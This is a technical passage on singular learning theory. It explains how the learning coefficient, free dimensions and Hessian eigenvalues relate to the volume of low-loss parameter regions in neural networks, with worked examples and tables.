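Hebbar's exceptions are compatible with Cooper's theorem. A network that doesn't distinguish two inputs can fit them only if they have the same correct output, so an arbitrarily small change to one of those outputs rules the solution out. Cooper's small change to the data therefore removes the regularities that such solutions rely on. Real tasks have many such regularities, so solutions can differ in their free dimensions, but the difference comes from how much each solution ignores about its inputs, which needn't match how many weights it uses.

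Bushnaq and colleagues give another example of freedom that depends on the data. If two ReLU units are active on exactly the same training examples, they behave like linear units on those examples, so one can mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights. This adds two free directions to the rescalings the units already have. A new example that activates only one of the units can remove both directions. Likewise, a linear dependence between hidden units may hold on every training example and fail elsewhere. So some directions that are free for the training loss are not free for the population loss.

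The scale of the inputs also affects the count of near-zero eigenvalues. If an input barely varies, the weights that act on its variation have little effect on the loss. In the photograph network, Kühn and Rosenow rescaled the 100 most variable directions in the input to equal variance and left the rest with much smaller variance. They attribute 26,748 of the 409,980 nearly flat directions to this low variance. Without the rescaling, the boundary between strongly curved and nearly flat directions was blurred, so a small change in the threshold could change the count more.

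### When counting gives the right exponent

A solution is minimally singular if the minimum-loss set around it is a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically in every direction away from that surface. For these solutions, the number of free dimensions determines exactly how fast the low-loss volume shrinks. The abx network is minimally singular at a = b = 1.

Suppose that such a solution has N parameters and that d′ is the number of directions leading away from the surface, so N − d′ dimensions are free. The volume calculation, which Carroll also gives, then has four steps:

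1. A result known as the Morse–Bott lemma guarantees a smooth change of coordinates after which the excess loss near the solution is exactly u₁² + … + u_d′². The other N − d′ coordinates don't appear in it.
2. The excess loss is below ε when the point (u₁, …, u_d′) lies within a distance √ε of zero. These points form a d′-dimensional ball of radius √ε.
3. The volume of a d′-dimensional ball is proportional to its radius to the power d′. Here that is (√ε)^d′, or ε^(d′/2).
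4. The free coordinates can take any value in the neighbourhood, so they multiply the volume by a constant. Returning to the original parameters stretches or shrinks volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. Neither step changes the exponent.

So V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d′/2), and the learning coefficient λ is d′/2.

This is easy to check in the abx network, because the coordinates u = ab and v = ln a preserve area. If a ranges from ½ to 2, then v has a range of ln 4, and the loss is below ε when u is within √ε of 1. The low-loss area is therefore 2√ε · ln 4, which is 0.277 for ε = 0.01 and 0.0277 for ε = 0.0001. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the area by a factor of 10, so the exponent is ½, as expected for d′ = 1. Someone who counted free weights would find none, conclude that d′ was 2, and expect the area to shrink by a factor of 100.

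Bushnaq and colleagues write the same result as λ = ½(N − N_free), where N_free is the number of ways to vary the parameters, separately or together, without affecting the loss. Each free direction lowers λ by ½. In Murfet's ten-variable example, the two free parameters reduce λ from 5 to 4.

Each additional free direction lowers the exponent by one half, which multiplies the volume by 1/√ε, apart from constants. At a tolerance of 0.0001, this factor is about 100, so ten additional free directions multiply the volume by about 10²⁰. A search using ten fewer parameters had the same advantage in the earlier illustration, where each used parameter had to stay within 1% of its range. For minimally singular solutions, the third premise (more free parameters mean more low-loss volume) is correct once ε is small enough.

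The same rule applies to Bayesian learning. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) uses the free energy, which is the negative logarithm of a region's posterior weight. After n examples, each used coordinate multiplies that weight by the integral of e^(−nu²), which is √(π/n). The d′ used coordinates therefore add (d′/2) log n plus a constant to the free energy, while the free coordinates add only a constant. With a million examples, one more used coordinate reduces a region's weight by a factor of about 1,000, as would a loss higher by seven millionths per example.

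How steeply the loss rises in the used directions affects the constant but not the exponent. Lau and colleagues treat steepness as less important because its contribution to the free energy stops growing as n increases. But with many used directions, its effect on the constant can be enormous. Suppose solution A uses 1,000 directions, with an excess loss of 2u² in each, and solution B uses 1,010, with an excess loss of u² in each. Every free coordinate has a range of 1. A has ten more free dimensions and a lower learning coefficient, but B has the larger volume unless ε is below about 10⁻²⁸, which is smaller than any tolerance that matters in practice.

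A solution is minimally singular when it has as many zero eigenvalues as free dimensions. It can have more zero eigenvalues than free dimensions but never fewer, because moving along the minimum-loss set doesn't change the loss. *The Landscape of Multi-Layer Linear Neural Network* (2021) proposes that the two counts are equal at typical minima of linear networks, and that extra zeros may appear where several pieces of the minimum-loss set meet. This happens in the last row of the table, where the lines a = 0 and b = 0 cross.

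When the counts differ, they still set limits on the learning coefficient λ. It is at least half the number of nonzero eigenvalues, because the loss rises quadratically in those directions. It is at most (N − d)/2, where d is the number of free dimensions, because the loss can't rise faster than quadratically away from the minimum-loss set. For x² + y⁴, these limits are ½ and 1, and finding where λ lies between them requires measuring the volume itself.

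## The learning coefficient and the growth of low-loss volume

Counting flat directions can only place the learning coefficient of x² + y⁴ between ½ and 1. To find its exact value, one has to measure how the low-loss volume V(ε) changes with the tolerance ε. Near a minimum of any analytic loss (one that equals a power series around every point), the volume follows this formula as ε goes to zero:

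V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive fraction, and m is the multiplicity, a positive whole number. The constant c doesn't depend on ε. When m is 1, the logarithm disappears and the volume is proportional to ε^λ.

With d parameters, λ is at most d/2, and it equals d/2 when the loss rises quadratically in every direction. In that case, the constant c is proportional to 1/√(det H), where det H is the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025, *From Global to Local*). If any eigenvalue is zero, this product is zero and c becomes infinite, so the volume can no longer be calculated from the Hessian alone.

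### Four volumes

Four small losses show where λ and m come from. Let every parameter range from −1 to 1.

The loss w² is below ε when w lies within √ε of zero. This interval has length 2√ε, so λ is ½. The loss w⁴ is below ε when w lies within ε^¼ of zero. This interval has length 2ε^¼, so λ is ¼.

The loss w₁²w₂² is below ε when |w₁w₂| is below δ = √ε. In the quarter of the square where both parameters are positive, if w₁ is less than δ, then w₂ can take any value up to 1, which contributes an area of δ. If w₁ is larger, w₂ must stay below δ/w₁, and integrating this bound over w₁ from δ to 1 contributes δ log(1/δ). The four quarters together have an area of 4δ(1 + log(1/δ)), which equals 4√ε + 2√ε(−log ε). The logarithmic term is larger when ε is small enough, so λ is ½ and m is 2.

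When both weights lie between −1 and 1, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is below ε wherever |w₁|w₂² is below δ = √ε. Consider the quadrant where both weights are positive. If w₂ is less than √δ, w₁ can take any value from 0 to 1, which contributes an area of √δ. If w₂ is larger, w₁ must be below δ/w₂², which contributes √δ − δ. The four quadrants have equal areas, so the total is 8ε^¼ − 4√ε. The ε^¼ term dominates for small ε and has no logarithmic factor, so λ is ¼ and m is 1.

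| Loss | Low-loss volume | λ | m | Shrinkage as ε falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2√ε | ½ | 1 | 100-fold |
| w⁴ | 2ε^¼ | ¼ | 1 | 10-fold |
| w₁²w₂² | 4√ε + 2√ε(−log ε) | ½ | 2 | 55-fold |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 8ε^¼ − 4√ε | ¼ | 1 | 9.5-fold |

A product is small whenever one of its factors is small, so the factor that rises most slowly determines λ, and w₁²w₂⁴ has the same λ as w⁴. In a sum of terms in separate parameters, every term has to be small, so the terms' learning coefficients add. For example, keeping the loss x² + y⁴ below ε confines x to within about √ε of zero and y to within about ε^¼, so the low-loss volume is proportional to ε^¾ and the learning coefficient is ¾.

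### One minimum or the whole model

The minima of a single loss can have different learning coefficients. For example, the minima of the loss w₁²w₂⁴ form the lines w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0. Near the point (0, ½), the factor w₂⁴ hardly changes, so the loss behaves like a multiple of w₁² and λ is ½. Near (½, 0), it behaves like a multiple of w₂⁴ and λ is ¼. At the origin, where the lines cross, λ is also ¼.

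The global learning coefficient is the smallest local value among the best parameter settings, which is ¼ here. Sumio Watanabe, the statistician who developed singular learning theory, originally studied this quantity. It describes a model and its data as a whole, so it can't distinguish between two solutions of the same network.

*Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Murfet and Wei, 2023), the first version of *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined a local coefficient for a single minimum. This coefficient uses the same volume formula but counts only the volume inside a small ball around the minimum. No setting in the ball may have a lower loss than the centre, and none with equal loss may have a lower λ. Around (0, ½), a ball of radius 0.4 meets these conditions, but one of radius 0.6 contains the origin and would give a coefficient of ¼.

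The ball may have to be very small. Around (0, 0.01), its radius must be below 0.01, and the loss inside it never rises much above 10⁻¹². The local coefficient there is ½, but at any loss tolerance a network could realistically reach, the more degenerate minima nearby would determine how the surrounding low-loss volume scales.

### The cost in bits

The learning coefficient can also be interpreted in terms of information. Each bit of information can halve a set of possibilities, so picking out a region that fills a fraction V of parameter space takes log₂(1/V) bits. Halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by about 2^(−λ), so picking out the smaller region takes about λ more bits.

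For w², each halving of the tolerance ε requires another half a bit, so ten halvings, which reduce the tolerance about a thousandfold, require 5 bits. For w⁴, the same ten halvings require 2.5 bits. If the loss rises quadratically in all d parameters, each parameter adds half a bit per halving, for a total of d/2 bits. A multiplicity above 1 makes the number of added bits slightly lower at any finite tolerance. For w₁²w₂², halving ε from 0.0001 adds 0.41 bits, and this number approaches half a bit only slowly as ε shrinks.

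Lau and colleagues similarly describe the coefficient as the information needed to nudge a model towards one parameter setting and away from others.

### Turning a loss into a product of powers

Most losses are neither products of powers nor sums of terms in separate parameters. The general method is to change variables until the loss becomes a product of powers, whose learning coefficient is easy to calculate.

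Suppose the loss near zero is u^(2k), and the change of variables stretches or squeezes space so that a short interval du has volume |u|^h du. The loss is below ε when |u| is below ε^(1/(2k)). Integrating |u|^h over that interval gives a volume proportional to ε^((h+1)/(2k)), so λ is (h+1)/(2k). With several coordinates, each has its own h and k, and λ is the smallest of these fractions. The multiplicity m is the number of coordinates that share the smallest fraction. For w₁²w₂², both coordinates have h = 0 and k = 1, so both fractions are ½ and m is 2.

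In 1964 the mathematician Heisuke Hironaka proved that suitable changes of variables exist for every analytic function, a theorem called resolution of singularities. One change of variables usually can't cover the whole neighbourhood of a minimum, so the method uses several, each covering a piece, and takes the smallest of the fractions found for the pieces.

For x² + y⁴, two substitutions deal with the main piece:

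1. Put x = uy. The loss becomes y²(u² + y²), and a small area dx dy becomes |y| du dy. The bracket is still zero at u = y = 0, so the loss isn't yet a product of powers.
2. Put u = vy. The loss becomes y⁴(v² + 1), and the area becomes y² dv dy. The bracket is now never zero, so only the power of y matters.

The power y⁴ gives k = 2 and the area factor y² gives h = 2, so the fraction is (2+1)/4 = ¾. Two other substitutions cover the rest of the neighbourhood. The substitution y = tx gives x²(1 + t⁴x²) with area factor |x|, so the fraction is 1. The substitution x = su², y = su gives s²u⁴(1 + s²) with area factor |s|u², so the fractions are ¾ for u and 1 for s. The smallest fraction is ¾, and only one coordinate reaches it in any substitution, so λ = ¾ and m = 1, in agreement with the direct argument.

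Watanabe defines the same λ and m using a zeta function, which is the integral of the excess loss raised to a power z, weighted by the prior. The largest z at which this function becomes infinite is −λ, and m is the power of the denominator factor that is zero there. With a constant prior of 1 on the range from −1 to 1 for each weight, the zeta function of w² is 2/(2z + 1), which becomes infinite at z = −½. For w₁²w₂² it is 4/(2z + 1)², and for w₁²w₂⁴ it is 4/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)).

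These calculations soon become unmanageable as the number of parameters grows. Hitchcock and Hoogland write that resolution of singularities is the only known way to compute λ exactly, and that it is intractable in general.

### Free energy

The volume formula also gives a general formula for the free energy, the negative logarithm of a region's posterior weight. After n examples, a setting whose excess loss is K keeps a share e^(−nK) of its weight. Settings with K well below 1/n keep nearly all of it, and settings with K far above 1/n lose almost everything. The region's weight is therefore roughly proportional to V(1/n), apart from a factor e^(−nL) for the training loss L at the minimum. Putting 1/n into the volume formula and taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's result:

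F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n

The error in this approximation stays bounded as n grows. To choose between models of different sizes, statisticians use an older formula, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is nL + (d/2) log n and so adds ½ log n for every parameter. The two formulas match when the loss rises quadratically in every direction. Otherwise, the BIC's penalty is too large.

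The BIC can greatly overstate the penalty even with two parameters. With a million examples, log n is 13.8. For w₁²w₂⁴, the penalty is 13.8 under the BIC and 3.5 under Watanabe's formula, so the BIC understates the region's weight by a factor of about 30,000. The multiplicity can also matter, since for w₁²w₂², λ log n is 6.9 and the multiplicity term reduces the penalty by 2.6.

As n grows, a lower λ offsets less extra loss per example. A λ lower by 100 offsets an extra loss of 0.0014 per example with a million examples, but only about 0.000002 with a billion.

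Watanabe's proof concerns a Bayesian learner whose prior gives some weight to the parameter settings around the minimum. It assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) describes going beyond this assumption as an open research problem. The proof also requires a technical condition on how much the loss varies between examples. This condition holds automatically if some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data. The formula also requires n to be large for a fixed model, but doesn't specify how large.

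### Changes of coordinates

The learning coefficient stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Lau and colleagues prove this with the same argument used for minimally singular solutions. The coordinate change multiplies volumes by a factor between two positive constants, which affects neither λ nor m.

The learning coefficient avoids the problem that rescaling caused for raw steepness. For the network abx, it is ½ at both (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), even though the curvatures at these points are very different. A change of coordinates can still alter the low-loss volume itself at every tolerance.

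The inverse must also be smooth. The substitution w = u³ is reversible, but its inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero. The loss w² becomes u⁶, and if the prior is uniform in u, the learning coefficient falls from ½ to ⅙. The same function can therefore have different learning coefficients in two architectures that can compute exactly the same set of functions.

### Dependence on the data

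*Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* defines λ for a model, a true distribution and a prior together, and all three can affect its value. The prior usually has no effect, because it changes λ only if it is zero or infinite at the minimum. For example, with a prior proportional to |w|, the loss w² has a learning coefficient of 1 instead of ½.

The function the network has to learn matters much more. In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, Graziani (2026) considers a network with one hidden unit that raises its input to a fixed power. If the unit squares its input, the network computes b(ax)², or ba²x². When the correct output is always zero, the loss is proportional to a⁴b², so λ is ¼ by the fourth calculation above. When the correct output is x², the loss is proportional to (ba² − 1)². Its minima form smooth curves, and the loss grows quadratically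 away from them, so λ is ½. For a unit that raises its input to the power r, λ is 1/(2r) for the zero function and ½ for any other function the network can learn.

The inputs also affect how the low-loss volume shrinks as the tolerance falls. Suppose a network computes ax₁ + bx₂, the correct output is zero, and the inputs are uncorrelated with an average of zero. If both inputs vary, the loss rises quadratically in a and b, so λ is 1. If x₂ is always zero, b is free and λ is ½. If x₁ has a variance of 1 and x₂ has a variance of one millionth, the loss is a² + 0.000001b² and λ is again 1. But while the tolerance is above about a millionth, b can still take any value from −1 to 1, and the volume shrinks almost as if λ were ½.

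A low λ also needn't mean that the learned function is simple. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1 that computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the correct function is f₂, the minimum is at w = 0 and the loss is proportional to w¹⁶, so λ is 1/16. If the correct function is f₁, the minimum is at w = 1, where the loss rises quadratically and λ is ½. The lookup table would need a much longer program than f₁, but it has more low-loss volume in this model.

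They accept that the example is contrived. They suggest that parameters in a real network act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions, so λ might reflect something less specific to the architecture. That is still a conjecture, so the argument that training favours search can't assume that a shorter algorithm has a lower coefficient.

### Exact values

Mathematicians have worked out λ for several families of models, usually with a separate analysis for each. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues list mixture models, Bayesian networks, restricted Boltzmann machines and some networks with one hidden layer among these families. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) covers factor analysis, a standard method for explaining many measurements by a few hidden causes. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) applies singular learning theory to low-rank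 adaptation, a common way of fine-tuning large models. Its main tool is a change of coordinates that separates the directions in which a model behaves regularly from the singular part.

The most complete results are for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row with no nonlinear function in between. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their global coefficient in 2024. The table gives its values for networks that are 100 units wide throughout and have to output zero for every input.

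| Layers of weights | Weights | Half the number of weights | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 3,750 |
| 4 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 2,750 |

Adding layers increases the number of weights but lowers λ when the correct function is zero, whereas λ is 5,000 at every depth when the correct function is an invertible matrix. Extra layers therefore create a preference for functions that discard information. The earlier example of two 2 × 2 matrices shows the same preference, with λ equal to 3/2 for the zero function and 2 for an invertible one.

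Hitchcock and Hoogland describe how to compute the local coefficient at any global minimum of a network whose layers all have the same width, using a formula based on work by Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi. The calculation becomes infeasible for larger networks, so they used it only for networks with up to about 10,000 parameters. They also warn against generalising from these networks. In a deep linear network, λ is always half the difference between the number of parameters and the number of free dimensions, but in general this is only an upper limit.

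Graziani proves a similar result for polynomial networks, whose hidden units raise their input to a fixed power. If the architecture's symmetries are the only small parameter changes that leave the network's function unchanged to first order, λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the number of symmetry dimensions. If some other change also has no first-order effect, and the minimum doesn't reduce to that of a smaller architecture, λ is strictly lower.

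*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives upper bounds on the local coefficient for nonlinear networks with an input layer, one hidden layer and an output layer. The bounds apply to many smooth activation functions, including tanh and swish, at certain minima where some hidden units are redundant.

Kurumadani compares the formula to shopping on a budget. Take a tanh network with one input, one output, 100 hidden units and no biases, which has to output zero. At the minimum where all 200 weights are zero, the rule works as follows:

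1. The power series of tanh contains only odd powers, so the shop stocks one item for each of them, at prices of 1, 3, 5 and so on.
2. The budget is the number of weights leading into redundant units. Here all the units are redundant, so the budget is 100.
3. The cheapest ten items cost 1 + 3 + … + 19, which is exactly 100.
4. The upper limit on λ is half the number of items bought, which is 5.

The limit is exact in this case, because it matches Aoyagi's earlier result for networks with one input. The BIC would use 100 instead of 5. The coefficient is so low because each term in the network's output is a product of small weights, and the higher terms contain many such weights, so the loss barely rises near zero. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* cautions that such exact values may apply only at tolerances far below any that matter in practice.

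With more inputs, the limit from Kurumadani's formula can be higher than the true learning coefficient. For a linear network with two 100 × 100 matrices and a correct output of zero, the formula gives 5,000, while the true value is 3,750.

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues restrict the number of parameters instead of the kind of model. They present the first algorithm that computes λ exactly for any polynomial loss in two parameters. The algorithm plots each term x^α y^β as the point (α, β) and draws a convex boundary around these points and everything above and to the right of them. If the boundary meets the diagonal at (δ, δ), then λ is 1/δ. For x² + y⁴, the points are (2, 0) and (0, 4), and the boundary meets the diagonal at (4/3, 4/3), so λ is 3/4.

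The plot can give the wrong learning coefficient if the coordinates are badly chosen. For the loss (x + y)², it gives 1, but the true value is ½ because the loss depends only on x + y. The algorithm detects such cases and changes coordinates until the plot gives the correct value. Its main advance is a limit on the number of changes needed, since earlier methods could run forever.

They applied it to polynomial networks that reuse one 2 × 2 weight matrix in every layer. The matrix depends on two parameters, so the network has two parameters at any depth. With squaring units and a correct output of zero, λ at the origin falls from ¾ for one layer to ¼ for two, 3/28 for three, 1/20 for four and 3/124 for five. The five-layer calculation took 220 seconds, and the calculation for the same network with cubing units didn't finish within an hour.

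Transformers are far beyond the reach of these methods, so researchers estimate their learning coefficients by sampling parameter settings near a solution.

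## Where parameter counts and the learning coefficient disagree

For a solution with N parameters, d free dimensions and r positive Hessian eigenvalues, the two limits on λ are

r/2 ≤ λ ≤ (N − d)/2

Here r is the rank of the Hessian, and N − d is the codimension of the minimum-loss set, which is the dimension of the full parameter space minus the dimension of the set. The limits they set on the learning coefficient are equal only at minimally singular solutions. At other solutions the limits can differ widely, and a solution with fewer free dimensions can have the lower learning coefficient.

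### Why the limits hold

The upper limit holds because the loss can't rise faster than quadratically near its minimum. At a small distance s from the minimum-loss set, the excess loss is at most Cs² for some constant C, so every setting within √(ε/C) of the set has an excess loss below ε. These settings form a tube whose cross-section has N − d dimensions, so its volume is proportional to ε^((N−d)/2). The low-loss volume is at least as large as the tube's, so λ is at most (N − d)/2. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) states this limit for any analytic loss.

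The lower limit follows from a change of coordinates that turns the excess loss into u₁² + … + u_r² + g, where g depends only on the other N − r coordinates and is never negative. If the excess loss is below ε, each uᵢ is within √ε of zero. The volume of the region with excess loss below ε therefore shrinks at least as fast as ε^(r/2), even if the other coordinates are unconstrained.

The function g gives another upper limit on λ. It has no quadratic terms, because the change of coordinates put those into the squares. It has no cubic terms, because near the minimum they would make it negative on one side. It therefore rises no faster than a fourth power, and confining its coordinates to within a multiple of ε^¼ keeps it below ε. Each zero eigenvalue then lowers λ from N/2 by at least ¼ and at most ½. If two solutions of the same network have different numbers of zero eigenvalues, the one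 with more is certain to have the lower λ only if it has more than twice as many.

The number of free dimensions does not set a lower limit on the learning coefficient λ. The loss x^(2k) has no free dimensions, but its λ is 1/(2k), which approaches zero as k grows.

### What lies between the limits

The gap between r/2 and (N − d)/2 is half the number of zero eigenvalues that don't correspond to free dimensions. The loss still rises in those directions, but more slowly than quadratically, and neither count measures how slowly.

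Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, works through a statistical model with one such direction. Someone picks one of two coins, tosses it twice and reports the number of heads. The model's three parameters are each coin's chance of heads and the chance of picking the first coin. If the data come from a fair coin, one solution has two fair coins and an equal chance of picking either.

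Changing the chance of picking the first coin doesn't affect the loss, because the two coins are identical. Raising both coins' chance of heads to 0.6 increases the loss by 0.041, and this increase is quadratic for small changes. But raising one coin's chance to 0.6 and lowering the other's to 0.4 changes only the spread of the number of heads, not the average. This increases the loss by just 0.0008, and the increase is proportional to the fourth power of the change. The three directions contribute 0, ½ and ¼, so λ is ¾, which lies between the limits of ½ and 1. The minimum-loss set here is a straight line, so a smooth minimum-loss set isn't enough to make a solution minimally singular.

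The gap can be much wider in a neural network. The earlier tanh network has one input, one output and 100 hidden units, and its correct output is zero. When all 200 weights are zero, the Hessian is also zero, so the lower limit on the learning coefficient is 0. The largest families of solutions nearby have 100 free dimensions, so the upper limit is 50. The true value is 5, which Kurumadani's shopping rule also gives.

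A second solution of this network also has 100 free dimensions and computes the same function. Its outgoing weights are zero, and its incoming weights are nonzero and all differ in size. Changing the outgoing weights raises the loss quadratically, so λ is 50. Counting free dimensions doesn't distinguish the two solutions, although one has ten times the learning coefficient of the other.

The spare units in a useful network can all have zero weights, even though the whole network can't. If the tanh network needs 10 units and has 100 spare ones, λ is 15 when all the spare units' weights are zero. λ is 60 when only their outgoing weights are zero and their incoming weights differ in size from one another and from those of the useful units. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, pushes spare units towards the all-zero arrangement, which is the more degenerate of the two.

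### A point with more volume than a line

The tanh solutions tie on free dimensions. In an example from the first version of *The Local Learning Coefficient*, free dimensions and λ give opposite orders. Lau and colleagues consider a model with two parameters that multiplies its input by (w₁ − 1)(w₁² + w₂²)². If the correct output is zero, the loss is proportional to

K = (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴

The loss is zero along the line w₁ = 1 and at the origin, and nowhere else. Every solution on the line has one free dimension, because w₂ can change without affecting the loss. The solution at the origin has none, because any small change to either parameter raises the loss. The solutions on the line are therefore more degenerate by free-parameter count.

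The low-loss areas give the opposite answer:

1. Near the origin, the first factor is close to 1, so K is about s⁸, where s is the distance from the origin. The loss is below ε within a disc of radius ε^(1/8), whose area is πε^(1/4). So λ is ¼.
2. Near the line, K is about (w₁ − 1)²(1 + w₂²)⁴. At a given w₂, the loss is below ε across a strip of width 2√ε/(1 + w₂²)². Adding up these widths along the whole line gives an area of π√ε, and a finite piece of the line gives less. So λ is ½.

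At a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁴, the area is about 0.31 around the point and at most about 0.03 around the line. At 10⁻⁸, the point has at least 100 times as much area as the line. The region around the point is already larger when the two low-loss regions separate, as ε falls below about 0.007, so its advantage isn't limited to tiny tolerances.

The same reversal appears in Bayesian learning. With a uniform prior, the posterior weight near the line falls in proportion to n^(−1/2) as the number of examples n grows, while the weight near the point falls in proportion to n^(−1/4). The point has about 3 times the line's weight after 100 examples and about 32 times after a million. If both solutions were minimally singular, the line would instead have about 1,000 times the point's weight after a million examples.

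Lau and colleagues also estimated both coefficients by sampling parameter settings near each solution, using 1,000 noisy examples. Across 500 repetitions, the estimates clustered around the true values and on average ranked the two solutions correctly.

Here too, the Hessian correctly ranks the point as more degenerate than the line, with two zero eigenvalues against one, but it overstates how degenerate the point is. If both parameters were really free, λ would be 0 and the loss would not rise in any direction. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* gives a similar example as a reason not to use the Hessian's rank as a model's effective dimension.

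### A linear network that outputs zero

In a small linear network, the misleading count is the number of zero eigenvalues of the Hessian. The earlier network multiplies its input by two 2 × 2 matrices, A and then B, and its correct output is zero. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the loss is proportional to the sum of the squared entries of BA. Each entry of BA is a sum of products of two weights, so near the origin, where all eight weights are zero, the loss rises no faster than the fourth power of the distance from the origin. All eight eigenvalues of the Hessian at the origin are therefore zero.

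The solutions are the pairs of matrices for which BA = 0. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi describe three families of solutions. In two of them, one matrix is zero and the other can be anything, which gives four dimensions each. The third is the five-dimensional family described earlier, in which A flattens the plane onto a line and B sends that line to zero. All three families meet at the origin, so the origin has five free dimensions and λ there is at most 3/2.

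The number 3/2 comes from the volume near the third family. To keep the loss below ε, A must shrink one direction almost to zero, which confines one number to about √ε. B must then shrink the remaining line almost to zero, which confines two more numbers to about √ε. The volume is therefore proportional to (√ε)³, or ε^(3/2). Near the first family, all four entries of A must be small, so the volume is much smaller, proportional to ε².

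An exact formula that Aoyagi and Watanabe published in 2005 confirms this value. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, set it out for a linear network with i inputs, h hidden units and o outputs, where the correct matrix has rank q. If no layer is too wide compared with the others and i + h + o + q is even, then

λ = io/2 − (i + o − h − q)²/8

With i = h = o = 2 and q = 0, the formula gives 2 − ½, or 3/2. The formula gives the lowest λ of any solution, which the origin attains because shrinking all the weights of any other solution towards zero does not change its λ. For layers 100 units wide, it gives the 3,750 reported earlier. All 20,000 eigenvalues of the Hessian at the origin of that network are zero, which would suggest a λ of 0.

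A typical solution in the five-dimensional family is minimally singular. It has only five zero eigenvalues, but its λ is also 3/2, so the three additional zero eigenvalues at the origin don't lower λ. Counting zero eigenvalues can even rank solutions by degeneracy in the wrong order. With four parameters, the loss w² + x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ has three zero eigenvalues and a λ of 5/4. The loss w² + x² has only two zero eigenvalues, but its λ is lower, at 1, because the loss is constant along both of its flat directions.

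| Model | Solution | Parameters | Free dimensions | Zero eigenvalues | Limits on λ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line and point | On the line | 2 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Line and point | At the origin | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 to 1 | ¼ |
| Two coins | Both fair, even choice | 3 | 1 | 2 | ½ to 1 | ¾ |
| 2 × 2 linear network | A zero, B invertible | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 × 2 linear network | Typical point of the third family | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
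| 2 × 2 linear network | All weights zero | 8 | 5 | 8 | 0 to 3/2 | 3/2 |
| 100 tanh units | Outgoing weights zero, incoming weights differ | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 tanh units | All weights zero | 200 | 100 | 200 | 0 to 50 | 5 |
| w² + x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ | All zero | 4 | 0 | 3 | ½ to 2 | 5/4 |
| w² + x² | All zero | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The third premise of the volume argument, that more free parameters mean more low-loss volume, therefore fails for some solutions that aren't minimally singular. Even if a search leaves more parameters free than a collection of heuristics, the heuristics could have the lower λ if the loss rises very slowly in some other directions around them. One would have to rule this out to show that the search has the lower λ.

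Linear networks are a partial exception, because free dimensions determine their lowest λ exactly. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi therefore describe them as "mildly singular". The tanh network shows that this exact relationship doesn't carry over to networks with curved activation functions.

### When a lower coefficient means less volume

The learning coefficient λ describes the volume only in the limit as the tolerance ε goes to zero. At any particular tolerance, the solution with the lower λ can have less volume.

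For x between −1 and 1, the losses 10⁻⁶x² and x⁴ have learning coefficients λ of ½ and ¼, so the second is more degenerate by this measure. But the first is so shallow that it never exceeds 10⁻⁶ in this range. The table gives the length of the interval in which each loss is below a given tolerance.

| Tolerance ε | Low-loss length, 10⁻⁶x² | Low-loss length, x⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 0.2 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.2 | 0.02 |
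| 10⁻¹² | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |

The shallow quadratic has more volume than x⁴ until ε falls to 10⁻¹². Since n examples correspond to a tolerance of about 1/n, a Bayesian learner would need about a trillion examples before it preferred x⁴.

Neither loss has any free dimensions, so counting them doesn't distinguish the two. Counting zero eigenvalues ranks x⁴ as more degenerate, as λ does. Counting near-zero eigenvalues gives both losses the same count if the threshold is above 0.000002.

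The tanh network has the same problem on a larger scale. Its hidden units compute similar curves, so many outgoing weights can change together with their effects nearly canceling. For the solution whose incoming weights differ, most of the Hessian's 100 positive eigenvalues are therefore extremely small. Its λ of 50 describes the volume only at tolerances small enough for all 100 to matter. At ordinary tolerances, the volume shrinks much more slowly as the tolerance decreases, and the tenfold difference between the two solutions may largely disappear.

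### A coefficient for each tolerance

One response is to measure how fast the volume shrinks at a chosen tolerance instead of in the limit. Bushnaq and colleagues define a learning coefficient that depends on ε:

λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε)

λ(ε) is the slope of a graph of log V against log ε. If λ(ε) is ¼, lowering the tolerance by 1% shrinks the volume by about ¼%. As ε goes to zero, λ(ε) approaches the ordinary λ.

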